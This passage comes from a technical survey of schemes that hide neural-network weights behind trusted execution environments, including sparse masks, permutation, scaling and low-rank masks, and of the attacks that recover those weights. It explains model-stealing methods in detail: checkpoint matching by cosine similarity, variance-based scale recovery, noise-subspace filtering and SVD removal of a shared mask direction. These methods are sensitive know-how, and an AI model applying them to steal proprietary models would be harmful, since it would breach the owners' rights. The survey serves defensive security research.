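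The controller explains only part of the gap. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues chose the filters at random but still changed weights only within those filters, they had to alter between 26% and 125% more weights to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. For VGG-11 on Fashion-MNIST, that means about 480 weights instead of 313. Concentrating the changes in a few filters therefore seems to matter more than finding the best filters.

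### Retraining the damaged network

An attacker with some labelled data can try to repair the network by fine-tuning it. NNSplitter spreads its changes over many layers to make this harder. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared this with altering a single layer of VGG-11. Changing the last layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Changing the first layer ruined the network, but fine-tuning on 10% of the training data reversed the damage. When the changes were spread out, fine-tuning on the same amount of data raised the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 10.78% to only 48.75%.

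NNSplitter did much worse in a later test. Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom*, applied it to three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10), then fine-tuned each damaged network on 10% of the training data. They tried two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lower rate, all six CIFAR models recovered to within a percentage point of their original accuracy or exceeded it. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 went from 9.99% to 93.00%, against an original 93.01%. The STL-10 models finished 3 to 19 points short.

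The results of fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. The damaged AlexNet scored 59.30% on CIFAR-10 before any retraining. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy to 9.99% at the higher rate but raised it to 84.31% at the lower one, slightly above the original. An attack that fails at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence. Bai and colleagues' version of NNSplitter did less initial damage to some models than the original study reported, as AlexNet's starting score shows. But ResNet-18 and VGG-16 started at guessing level on both CIFAR datasets and still recovered.

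### Phantom's added layers

Phantom, an alternative from Bai and colleagues, leaves the original weights alone and adds small convolution layers that mislead the network. The graphics processor computes both the real and the added paths, and a key in the TEE records which results to keep.

Phantom ranks the network's layers by sensitivity to decide where to put the added layers. For a network with N layers, it builds N test versions, each with one extra convolution after a different layer. It trains only that convolution, to maximize the network's error, and then attacks each version by fine-tuning it on 10% of the training data. The lower the accuracy after the attack, the higher the layer ranks. The recommended setting keeps the top three.

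Phantom then uses reinforcement learning to design the layers it adds after those. Each chosen layer is followed by up to six slots, which can each stay empty or hold a convolution with a filter 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. The reward weighs a performance score against the added delay. To avoid training every candidate, Phantom calculates this score from the untrained network by comparing which neurons different pictures activate. It then trains the added layers of the final design to maximise error while keeping the original weights fixed. The whole process took 18 to 38 hours per model on one graphics card.

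When the device runs the model, the TEE picks the real result with bitwise operations that take the same steps whatever the key, so their timing and memory use do not reveal the key. A one-time pad hides the data going back to the graphics processor. Without it, an attacker could see which path's result went on to the next layer.

Without the key, accuracy fell to about 10% on the ten-class datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning barely helped. With 10% of the training data, models with three protected layers averaged 8.49% accuracy at one learning rate and 9.23% at the other, while the same networks trained from random weights on that data averaged 51.32%. Bai and colleagues tried eight learning rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 0.9 down to 0.000001, and accuracy stayed between 10% and 20%.

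These numbers show that the damaged network is a very poor starting point for training, but the original weights may still be at risk because an attacker could remove the added layers first. Bai and colleagues consider only removal by brute-force search. For ResNet-18, they count about 43 trillion possible arrangements of 18 added layers, which would take some 175,000 years to test one by one.

An attacker could do better by comparing the layers with those of a public model. Bai and colleagues made their private models by fine-tuning public ones trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so an original layer should resemble its counterpart in the public model, while an added layer has no counterpart. They did not test this comparison. One passage in their paper has the TEE mask the layer parameters too, which could prevent the comparison, but removing a dense mask from the weights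 would bring back all the computation of the multiplication.

Bai and colleagues also tried to copy the models by sending them 30,000 pictures and training substitutes on the answers. The substitutes averaged 6.99% accuracy, no better than guessing, which suggests the answers came from models running without the key. Someone with a working device would get correct answers instead.

Phantom is much faster when it protects only three layers. On a server with a recent version of Intel SGX, ResNet-18 processed a batch of 100 pictures in 11.33 milliseconds with three layers protected. Protecting every layer took 37.11 milliseconds, longer than running the whole network inside the TEE, which took 34.27. Moving data between the TEE and the graphics processor took up 57% of the time in the three-layer version, so counting only the TEE's multiplications understates the running time of any scheme that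 needs a correction at many layers.

### Finding and repairing altered weights

The main objection to sparse masks is that they leave nearly all the private weights readable to an attacker, more than 99.99% of them in the VGG-11 example. The attacker still has to find the altered weights and replace them with values close to the originals.

Magnitude reveals the positions of the missing weights, because the graphics processor never receives those weights. Li and colleagues started with a public model of the same architecture and copied in all the exposed private weights, leaving the public values in the missing positions. They then trained this surrogate on labels obtained by querying the protected model, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. They tested 20 combinations of network and dataset.

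On average, the surrogates were 3.85 times as accurate as the black-box reference, compared with 4.57 times for fully exposed models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.84% accuracy, compared with 81.63% for the exposed model and 15.41% for the reference. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the surrogate came within ten percentage points of the exposed model. Magnitude protected the model in two cases, both with ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-34 surrogate reached only 14.31%, compared with 91.05% for the exposed model.

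Protecting more weights helps, but it soon defeats the purpose of protecting only a few. Li and colleagues had to move an average of 82% of the computation into the TEE to make attacks no more effective than the black-box reference. They did not test NNSplitter because preparing its models takes too much training, but they raised the same objection to its exposed weights.

NNSplitter hides the positions of the changed weights, and its security depends on the attacker not finding them. An attacker who does find them can easily repair the weights, even without a public model, because their original values were all close to c. Since c is an average of layer medians, which a few hundred changes hardly affect, the attacker can calculate it from the exposed weights.

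The altered weights may also stand out by their size, because NNSplitter moves weights from near the median towards the ends of the permitted range. Zhou, Luo and colleagues simulated an attacker who clips every weight to a narrower range. As the range narrowed, accuracy first rose as clipping shrank the altered weights, then fell as it damaged normal ones. Accuracy never reached 50%, but clipping is a crude repair that leaves each altered weight at the edge of the new range instead of moving it back near the median.

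*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), the conference paper that Li and colleagues later extended, describes a statistical attack on another scheme, ShadowNet, which adds random noise to its weights and shuffles its filters. The noise made the variance of the weights about 10,000 times larger, so the attacker could tell that the noise was gone when the variance fell below 0.01. The attacker then matched each filter to the most similar one in a public model to find its original position. The attack required no task data, and Li and colleagues report that it recovered 95% of the obfuscated weights.

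An attacker can also use a public checkpoint to find altered weights that look normal. Suppose three weights in a column of the public model are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.21, −0.10 and 0.04. The defender then replaces the middle one with 0.18, which doesn't stand out because it is smaller than its neighbour 0.21. But the differences from the public column are 0.01, 0.28 and −0.01, so the attacker can identify the altered weight and repair it by restoring −0.10.

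Zhou, Li and colleagues use this idea in one stage of Collapse, a larger attack on combined schemes. They first fit a factor a_j to each column, in case the defender has rescaled it. They then score each exposed weight E_ij against the public weight P_ij:

R_ij = |E_ij − a_j·P_ij| / √(u_i·v_j)

Here u_i and v_j are the typical sizes of the differences in row i and column j, so a weight scores highly only if it differs more than other weights in its row and column. The attacker replaces the highest-scoring weights with public values and fine-tunes the resulting model.

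In tests on BERT-Base, this method found 99.22% of the altered weights, and 99.36% of the weights it flagged had been altered. The defence in that experiment also reordered and rescaled the columns and added a second mask, so a sparse mask by itself should be no harder to find. This explains the results in the first section, where surrogates recovered from NNSplitter averaged within 0.6 points of the exposed models.

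Changing the mask regularly would weaken the protection. If each new mask covers a random 1% of the weights, only one weight in 10,000 is masked in both of any two copies, on average. Almost every weight that matches in both copies is therefore genuine, and where they differ, a third copy usually shows which value is genuine. NNSplitter and Magnitude both keep their masks fixed.

### Making altered weights look ordinary

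Song, Xiong and Sun (2026) address the statistical part of this problem in *DistShield*. They found that existing methods leave altered weights in unusual clusters, and used these clusters to recover over 97% of a protected model's performance without any queries or training.

Song, Xiong and Sun's scheme, DistShield, chooses replacement values that preserve the overall distribution of the weights, so that no cluster appears. It narrows down the critical weights by repeated pruning, which is meant to make it practical for large language models. It protects only 0.013% of the parameters, or about 77 weights in a BERT-Base layer of the size described above. Song, Xiong and Sun report that it cut the accuracy of model-stealing attacks by a factor of ten and added 11% to the TEE's computing time.

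This answers the objection for an attacker who has only the exposed weights, but probably not for one who also has the public checkpoint. In the three-weight example, 0.18 fits the distribution but differs from its public counterpart by 0.28. Such differences can remain because preserving the distribution only controls which values appear in a layer, and the comparison with a checkpoint depends on their positions.

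Protecting fewer weights does not help against this comparison either, because the attacker does not have to identify exactly which weights were altered. The attacker could replace the most suspicious 1% of all weights with public values, which is about 77 times as many weights as DistShield alters. Most of the replaced weights would not have been altered, but fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so their public values would be close to the private ones. In Li and colleagues' surrogates for Magnitude, the largest 1% of weights had public values, and most of the surrogates still worked well.

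If the defender kept each change as small as the changes fine-tuning makes, altering a few dozen weights per layer would be unlikely to ruin the network. The defender would have to alter many more, and the TEE would have to store and correct all of them.

DistShield is more promising for a network that its owner trained from scratch, because an attacker has no related public model to compare it with. The attacker would then have to rely on statistics, which DistShield is designed to defeat, or on fine-tuning, which restored most of the NNSplitter models when the attacker had 10% of the training data.

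## Reordering and rescaling the weights

A sparse mask leaves most of the private weights readable. Another group of schemes disguises all of them by reordering the columns of the weight matrix W or multiplying them by secret numbers.

### How the TEE reverses each operation

In column permutation, the defender puts the columns of W in a secret order. The released matrix is WΠ, where Π is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. In column scaling, the defender multiplies each column by its own secret non-zero number. The released matrix is WD, where D is a diagonal matrix containing those numbers.

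Each column of W produces one column of the output, so reordering or rescaling W's columns does the same to the columns the graphics processor returns. The TEE then moves the output columns back into order, or divides each by its secret number.

Suppose W has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (1, 0.1), and the input X is (1, 2). The correct output is (10.9, 1.2). The defender multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the attacker sees the columns (5, 0.5) and (6.2, 7.8). The graphics processor returns (6, 21.8). The TEE swaps these two numbers, then divides the first by 2 and the second by 5, which recovers the correct output (10.9, 1.2).

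For m input rows and n columns, undoing the scaling takes mn divisions, or about 590,000 for a BERT-Base layer and 768 tokens. That is one division for every 768 multiplications in the product. Undoing a permutation takes only copying. When Zhou and colleagues timed both on such a layer, the TEE took 0.87 milliseconds to undo the scaling and 4.12 to undo the permutation, so moving the data took longer than dividing it. A sparse mask took 7.43 milliseconds. The graphics processor computed the product in 0.23 milliseconds.

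A defender can also reorder the rows of W, and the TEE must then reorder the inputs to match. Swapping the two rows in the example changes the input from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The product is then (10.9, 1.2) and needs no further correction.

### Five schemes

Reordering and rescaling take little enough computation to apply to every layer, and many schemes use them. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined how secure such weight obfuscation is for on-device language models. Of the eight earlier schemes it compared, only one mixes columns together.

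*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022), the simplest of the five methods described here, multiplies all the weights of a layer by one secret number. It does this to randomly selected layers, which run on the graphics processor, and keeps the others in the TEE. A positive factor passes unchanged through a ReLU, as in coupled scaling without a TEE, so the TEE can remove several layers' factors together. The TEE also replaces the secret numbers periodically. Soter took up to 72.6% less time than running the whole network inside Intel SGX, with no loss of accuracy.

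ShadowNet (2023) protects the filters of convolutional networks by shuffling them, multiplying each by a secret number and adding noise. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that ShadowNet gives the graphics processor some information about the noise so that it can do part of the correction, and the attacker can read that information too. Wang and colleagues list ShadowNet among the schemes whose keys the TEE can update periodically. They also adapted it to language models, and on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) it took 6.04 seconds per input, compared with 23.29 seconds for running the whole model inside SGX.

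*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the weights of each transformer layer in their own secret order, which stays fixed after the model ships. A layer gives correct results only if its input arrives in the same order, so the TEE reorders the data between layers. An attacker who saw the same numbers before and after this step could work out the order, so the TEE also hides them with a one-time pad.

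Li and colleagues tested TransLinkGuard on 20 combinations of model and dataset. The attacker fine-tuned the locked weights on about 1% of the training data. The resulting surrogates were on average 1.01 times as accurate as those of a black-box attacker, compared with 2.50 times for unprotected models. The TEE did less than 0.1% of the arithmetic, but Li and colleagues did not measure running time.

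Moving data into and out of the TEE can take much longer than the arithmetic. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calculated the transfers needed for LLaMA3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, with an input of 128 tokens. ShadowNet would need 448 transfers to produce one token. They would move about 1.3 gigabytes in total, which would take about 1.3 seconds at a typical speed for Arm TrustZone. TransLinkGuard would need 155 transfers.

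CoreGuard needs five, because all its locked layers share one secret order, which is fixed before the model ships. The defender reorders the columns of the matrices that produce each layer's output, so the output is already in the order the next layer needs. The TEE therefore has to set the order only once per pass through the network. It does so halfway through, because an attacker could get around this step at the beginning or end of the network by retraining a single layer. Even with a task's entire training set, the attacker's surrogates averaged only 1.17 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 9.58 times for unprotected models.

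TSQP (2025) protects quantised networks by leaving the integer weights outside the TEE and keeping inside it the fixed scale needed to restore them. The integers could still resemble those of the public checkpoint, so the owner also trains the private model to resemble that checkpoint less. TSQP was the fastest scheme that Wang and colleagues timed. It took 1% to 2% longer than Slalom, an older system that computes the same products on the graphics processor without hiding the weights.

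### What the disguise leaves visible

A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Permutation changes the arrow's place in the list, and scaling changes its length, but neither changes the direction in which it points. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two columns u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two columns' lengths. A result of 1 means that the columns point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Multiplying u by a positive number scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the result stays the same. Multiplying it by a negative number reverses the sign of the result, which is just as easy to recognise.

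This matters because fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. Suppose the private columns in the example came from a public checkpoint with columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). The attacker sees (5, 0.5) and (6.2, 7.8), which don't look much like the public columns, but cosine similarity still matches them. The similarity between (3, 4) and (6.2, 7.8) is about 0.9996, compared with 0.68 between (3, 4) and (5, 0.5). For (1, 0), the similarity is 0.995 with (5, 0.5) and 0.62 with (6.2, 7.8). The attacker can therefore tell that the columns were swapped.

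The lengths then reveal the scaling. The column (6.2, 7.8) has length 9.96 and its public counterpart has length 5, so the ratio is 1.99, close to the secret factor of 2.

In a real layer the pairs are much easier to tell apart, because unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are usually almost perpendicular. Wang and colleagues measured this on three models using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Fine-tuning moved a private column an average of 0.0006 from its public counterpart, or about 2 degrees. The nearest wrong column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees, and a random one was 0.995 away.

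This undermines an argument in both the TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard papers, that the chance of guessing a secret order of d items is only 1 in d!, the number of possible orders. For d = 512, that number has 1,167 digits. But an attacker with the public checkpoint can identify each item separately, which takes at most 512 × 512 = 262,144 comparisons. Both schemes reorder the rows of some matrices and the columns of others, but never both in the same matrix. Each row or column that moves therefore keeps its own entries in order, and the attacker can compare it with those in the public checkpoint.

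Soter hides less than column scaling does because it scales the whole matrix by a single factor, which preserves the order of the columns and their relative lengths.

Changing the keys does not help either. Each new key produces another disguised copy with the same directions, and one copy is enough for the comparison. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent changes can even weaken lightweight schemes such as sparse masks.

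### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack called ArrowMatch, which uses the public checkpoint to undo the reordering and estimate the scaling, then fine-tunes the result. They tested it against Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo, another scheme that combines scaling with permutation. The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, using ViT-Base, BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL with three image datasets and four text datasets. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data.

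The next table gives surrogate accuracy for some of these combinations. Food-101 is a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of dish.

| Model and task | Soter | TSQP | TransLinkGuard | ShadowNet | White-box bound | Black-box reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 87.77% | 86.77% | 89.89% | 89.50% | 92.76% | 44.08% |
| ViT-Base, Food-101 | 83.38% | 81.83% | 85.56% | 84.61% | 91.49% | 36.25% |
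| BERT-Base, MNLI | 83.16% | 82.73% | 83.58% | 83.43% | 83.91% | 56.48% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 79.93% | 73.29% | 81.15% | 81.08% | 81.15% | 42.64% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 94.72% | 95.18% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 66.97% |

Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate comes within five percentage points of the white-box bound. By that definition, 53 of the 60 attacks (five schemes on 12 combinations each) succeeded. Five of the seven failures were on Food-101, one for each scheme, but even there the surrogates were at least 45 points above the black-box reference. In all 60 attacks, the surrogate was more than 11 points above the reference.

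Wang and colleagues recovered at least 99.98% of the column positions in every combination they checked, including Food-101. The loss on Food-101 must therefore have another cause, possibly the column lengths, which matched less closely there than on any other dataset.

Soter and TSQP protected models slightly better than the other schemes. However, Soter kept 20% of the weights inside the TEE in these tests, which adds a lot of computation there, and TSQP requires extra training.

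The same experiments help explain why TransLinkGuard passed its original test, in which the attacker did not use the most helpful information available. When the attacker fine-tuned the reordered weights without first matching them to the checkpoint, the surrogates averaged 0.68 times the black-box reference. With ArrowMatch, they averaged 1.68 times, close to the 1.70 times for fully exposed models.

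ArrowMatch also works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Across three such models, the surrogates averaged 1.66 to 1.70 times the black-box reference, depending on the scheme, compared with 1.75 times for exposed models.

Newer language models are no safer. Zhou and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on three text tasks with their attack, Collapse, which includes the same kind of matching. Against both TransLinkGuard and TSQP, the surrogates were never more than 2.6 points below the white-box bound. The larger model scored 89.65% on MNLI under TransLinkGuard and 90.23% under TSQP, both more than 17 points above the black-box reference. The tests covered only each scheme's change to the weights, so they provide little evidence about the extra training in TSQP.

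### A statistical attack with a public model

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) identifies a related weakness and presents the Model Stealing Attack with Prior (MSP). The "prior" is what the attacker already knows from the public model.

MSP also matches reordered weights by their similarity to public ones. For scaling, it uses variance, which measures how widely the weights in a matrix spread around their average. Multiplying every weight by 3 makes the variance 9 times as large. Fine-tuning changes the variance very little, so a matrix with 9 times the variance of its public counterpart has almost certainly been multiplied by 3 or −3. This is especially relevant to Soter, which uses one factor for a whole layer. MSP can locate the altered weights in a sparse mask because they stand out as anomalies.

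Xiong and colleagues report that surrogates built from existing schemes reached 3.37 times the black-box accuracy. The figure fell to 0.94 under their own defence, LoRO, which adds a low-rank mask. Such ratios depend heavily on the reference accuracy, so the 3.37 does not mean that MSP is twice as strong as ArrowMatch. A surrogate with 90% accuracy has a ratio of 1.8 if the reference is 50%, but 3.6 if the reference is 25%.

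### How much depends on the public checkpoint

Both attacks need a public model that closely resembles the private one. Keeping the private model's origin secret is unlikely to prevent them. Both Wang et al. and Zhou et al. assume that the attacker can identify the checkpoint with existing fingerprinting methods. The attacker can see the sizes and arrangement of the layers, which already narrows down the candidates, and can then confirm the right one by comparing its columns with the disguised ones. Nearly every disguised column has an almost perfect match in the true checkpoint, whereas an unrelated model of the same size should offer almost none.

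Heavier fine-tuning would make matching harder, but probably only if it changed the model enormously. If training rotated a column by 45 degrees, its similarity to its public counterpart would still be 0.71, while Wang and colleagues measured a similarity of only about 0.20 for the nearest wrong column. TSQP's extra training is meant to move the private model away from the public one, and Wang and colleagues searched for the settings that did this best without losing too much accuracy. The surrogates still averaged 1.64 times the black-box reference, only slightly less than for the other schemes. None of these studies tested a model given a second long round of general training on a large private dataset, which might move the columns further.

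If the owner trained the model from scratch, an attacker has no public model to match its weights against. Wang and colleagues accept that lightweight schemes may be adequate in that case. Li and colleagues designed CoreGuard with similar models in mind, citing BloombergGPT for finance and Med-PaLM 2 for medicine, which have few open equivalents.

*CoreGuard* used LLaMA3-8B and three other public models to stand in for proprietary ones, and its black-box attacker knew only the architecture. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an attacker with all the training data scored 53.07% with the unprotected LLaMA3-8B weights, 6.22% with the locked weights and 4.05% with the architecture alone. These results are good evidence that locking the weights protects a model with no public relative. They are weaker evidence for a private model fine-tuned from LLaMA3-8B, because the attacker could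 download the original and start from there.

Scaling alone may be weak even if the attacker has no checkpoint. An attacker on Soter has to find only one number for each disguised layer, and could try to learn these numbers by training, as the second section described for quantised models. Permutation should be harder to undo this way because an order, unlike a scale, cannot be adjusted in small steps.

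A permutation scheme can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that broke a system modelled on TransLinkGuard without using a public checkpoint. The attack exploits the one-time pad that hides the reordering.

The TEE has to subtract the pad's effect on the layer's output, and calculating that effect takes as much work as computing the layer itself. For LLaMA-3 8B, this took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. A faster design stores ten random noise vectors and their effects in the TEE, and mixes them in new random proportions each time. This cut the delay to 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

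The resulting noise looks different every time, but it is always a combination of the same ten vectors. In a layer with 14,336 inputs, it covers only ten of 14,336 possible directions. An attacker who has seen enough samples can identify those ten and filter them out, exposing the secret order. Saini and colleagues recovered a layer's order in about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. Their reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original. Storing more noise vectors only made the attack slower.

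Soter reuses ten stored vectors in a similar way, to check whether the graphics processor is returning correct results. Saini and colleagues could distinguish these checks from real data, which would let an attacker tamper with the real results unnoticed.

The attack on the TransLinkGuard-like system assumes a more active attacker than most of this research does, one who sends chosen inputs to the TEE instead of just recording normal use. It also depends on the system reusing the same noise pad. *TransLinkGuard* allows for calculating the pad's effect in advance, so a defender could prepare a fresh pad for every token and avoid the flaw. But by Saini and colleagues' figures, a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory could hold enough pads for only about 56 tokens of LLaMA-3 8B output, even with nothing else stored there.

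## Adding a low-rank mask

Reordering and rescaling do not change any column's direction, and ArrowMatch exploits this. Adding a mask changes the directions. A dense random mask does this well, but the TEE must do as much work to remove it as to compute the layer. A low-rank mask also changes every weight, and the TEE can remove it with far less arithmetic.

### What the correction costs

The defender draws two secret matrices, A and B, each with n rows but only r columns, and releases W + ABᵀ. The mask ABᵀ is the same size as W, but each of its columns is a linear combination of the r columns of A, so its rank is at most r. When r is 1, every column of the mask is a multiple of A's only column.

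The graphics processor returns XW + XABᵀ, and the TEE has to subtract the second term. It first computes XA, which takes mnr multiplications and gives a matrix with only r columns. Multiplying this by Bᵀ takes another mnr. The correction therefore takes 2mnr multiplications, a fraction 2r/n of the mn² needed for the layer. If the TEE computed ABᵀ first, it would have to multiply X by a dense n × n matrix, which takes as many multiplications as the layer itself.

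In the small layer from the first section, W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), X is (1, 2) and the correct result is (3, 9). If A is the column (2, 1) and B is the column (3, −1), the mask has rows (6, −2) and (3, −1), so the attacker sees a matrix with rows (9, −1) and (3, 3). The graphics processor returns (15, 5). The TEE computes XA = 4, multiplies B by 4 to get (12, −4), and subtracts that from (15, 5) to get (3, 9).

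In a BERT-Base layer with n = 768, the correction at rank 8 requires about 2% as much computation as the layer. At rank 384 it requires as much as the layer, and above that the TEE would do less work by computing XW itself. Storage shrinks in the same proportion, from 589,824 numbers for a dense mask to 12,288 for the two factors at rank 8.

### How much a low rank can hide

*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) analysed a related problem, in which a user adds fresh low-rank masks to two secret matrices and a server multiplies them. The entries come from a finite field, a number system with finitely many values.

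Their results are encouraging if the server starts out knowing nothing about the matrices' entries. Suppose each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the server has a 50% chance of guessing any one of them correctly. With masks of rank 10, seeing the masked matrices raises that chance to at most 50.05%, however much computing power the server has.

However, someone stealing a fine-tuned model can already get a close estimate of every weight from a public checkpoint. Cohen and colleagues extend their guarantee to matrices that the server can partly predict, but the bound weakens quickly. By their formula, it becomes meaningless once the server knows 2r entries exactly. For two 768 × 768 matrices and masks of rank 8, that is 16 entries out of more than a million. Beyond that point, the bound no longer rules out an attack, although this does not prove that one will work.

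The low rank also lets an attacker check a guess at the true matrix W. The released matrix minus W has rank r or less, so the attacker can subtract the guess from the released matrix and calculate the rank of the remainder. If the guess is P, the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, the remainder is ABᵀ + (W − P), which is the mask plus the changes from fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of a matrix, and the mask's r directions should stand out if the mask is much larger than the fine-tuning changes.

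### LoRO

LoRO, which Xiong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses low-rank masks to avoid two problems with dense ones. Removing dense masks inside the TEE can make inference a hundred times slower. Dense masks for a language model with 7 billion weights also take up several gigabytes, while edge TEEs typically have at most 128 megabytes of secure memory.

Low-rank factors take much less space, but they can still fill a small TEE. For example, if all 7 billion weights were in 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, there would be about 417 matrices, and their rank-8 factors would take 109 megabytes at four bytes per number. LoRO therefore stores a few factors and reuses them to build the masks for every layer, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to megabytes.

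Xiong and colleagues tested LoRO on Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone. They report an average inference latency of 1.49×, compared with 112× for running the model inside the TEE. LoRO did not reduce accuracy, and it requires no retraining or changes to the model's structure.

LoRO also resisted MSP, but that attack is designed to undo reordering, scaling and sparse masks, and does not search for a few directions that all the columns share. Reusing factors across layers may add to the risk, because an attacker could combine evidence from those layers. The best evidence on whether searching for shared directions works comes from attacks on ArrowCloak, whose mask has rank one.

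### ArrowCloak's shared direction

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak after their ArrowMatch attack had broken five earlier schemes. It disguises each layer in three steps:

1. The defender draws random coefficients k₁ to kₙ and uses them to combine the columns of W into one secret column, v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. Each column wᵢ becomes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where pᵢ is a secret positive scale and qᵢ is a secret multiple of v.
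3. The defender puts the resulting columns in a secret order.

In matrix form, the released weights are (WD + vqᵀ)Π, where D is the diagonal matrix of scales, q is the list of multiples and Π is the permutation. The term vqᵀ is a rank-one mask.

To recover the output, the TEE puts the returned columns back in order, subtracts (Xv)qᵀ and divides each column by its scale. Xv takes only mn multiplications, and multiplying it by qᵀ takes another mn.

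For example, suppose the private columns are (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 3) and (−1, −1, 1), and the input is (1, 2, 1). The correct output is (3, 5, −2). With every k equal to 1, v is (0, 0, 6). If the scales are 2, 3 and 1 and the multiples of v are 5, 10 and 2, the columns become (2, 0, 34), (0, 3, 69) and (−1, −1, 13). The defender moves the last column to the front, and the graphics processor returns (10, 36, 75).

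The TEE puts these numbers back in order as (36, 75, 10). It computes Xv = 6, multiplies it by 5, 10 and 2, and subtracts the results (30, 60, 12), leaving (6, 15, −2). It then divides by the scales to get (3, 5, −2).

The example also shows how ArrowCloak defeats ArrowMatch. Suppose the public checkpoint has almost the same columns as the private model. All three released columns are now most similar to the public version of (0, 1, 3), with cosine similarities of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, because that column lies closest to v. Comparing the columns therefore no longer reveals their order.

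In Wang and colleagues' tests, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than an attack on a model held entirely inside the TEE. On a machine with Intel SGX, ArrowCloak cut inference latency by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model inside the TEE.

### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering ArrowCloak's weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes. In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers s and publishes many equations about it. Each equation consists of a random list a and a number b:

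b = a·s + e (mod q)

Here e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. For example, if q = 17, the secret s is (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), the exact sum is 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47. The remainder is 13, and adding an error of 1 gives the published number, 14. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations, but cryptographers believe the errors make finding it infeasible for suitable sizes and error distributions.

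ArrowCloak's equation can be written in a similar form. If T stands for the whole secret transformation, the released matrix is WT, and the public checkpoint P satisfies

P = (WT)·T⁻¹ + (P − W)

P takes the place of b, the released matrix WT takes the place of a, T⁻¹ is the secret, and the fine-tuning difference P − W is the error. Wang and colleagues converted the entries of these matrices to whole numbers. They also checked that the differences roughly followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and were spread widely enough.

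In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues raised three objections in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The most basic is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as LWE, one would have to prove that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE shows at most that an LWE solver would break ArrowCloak. Similarly, factoring 15 is easy even though it is a case of integer factoring, which is hard for large numbers.

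The conversion to whole numbers also breaks the equation. The method multiplies each matrix by a constant Δ and then rounds it, so the product of two matrices grows by a factor of Δ² while the other terms grow only by a factor of Δ. With Δ = 10, the true statement 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 turns into 5 × 4 = 2. Taking remainders does not fix this. The published argument does not rescale the product or account for the rounding errors.

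The third objection is that ArrowCloak may not meet the randomness assumptions of standard LWE, in which the lists a are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. In ArrowCloak, the released matrix and the differences P − W both depend on the private weights, and the secret T⁻¹ has a special structure. Checking only the distribution of the differences cannot settle whether the matrix, differences and secret together behave like LWE.

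Real models often fail even that check. Liu and colleagues found that, after conversion to whole numbers, the differences were wide enough in every layer they tested. The differences followed a Gaussian distribution in all 73 layers of a BERT-Base model, but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image classifier and none of the 256 layers of two image generators.

MOSAIC, a paper by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released on 31 July 2026, had already found a flaw in the LWE argument. According to Liu and colleagues, it noted that replacing the fine-tuning differences with fresh, independent Gaussian noise gives results that an observer can tell apart from the real ones. This criticism and the three objections invalidate the proof, but they do not provide a way to recover the weights.

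### How the shared direction shows up

The weights are recoverable because every column's mask points along v. In ArrowCloak's released code, the coefficients k are whole numbers from 0 to 4. If a layer has 768 unrelated columns of similar length, v is about 68 times as long as a typical column. The multiple of v varies between released columns, so they differ mainly along v, and reordering them does not change that direction.

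Liu and colleagues use this in an attack called ArrowRevelio, which needs only the public checkpoint and the released weights:

1. It subtracts the average released column from every column and uses SVD to find the direction in which the columns vary most. This is the estimate of v's direction.
2. It removes that direction from both the released and the public columns.
3. It compares the remaining parts by cosine similarity and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
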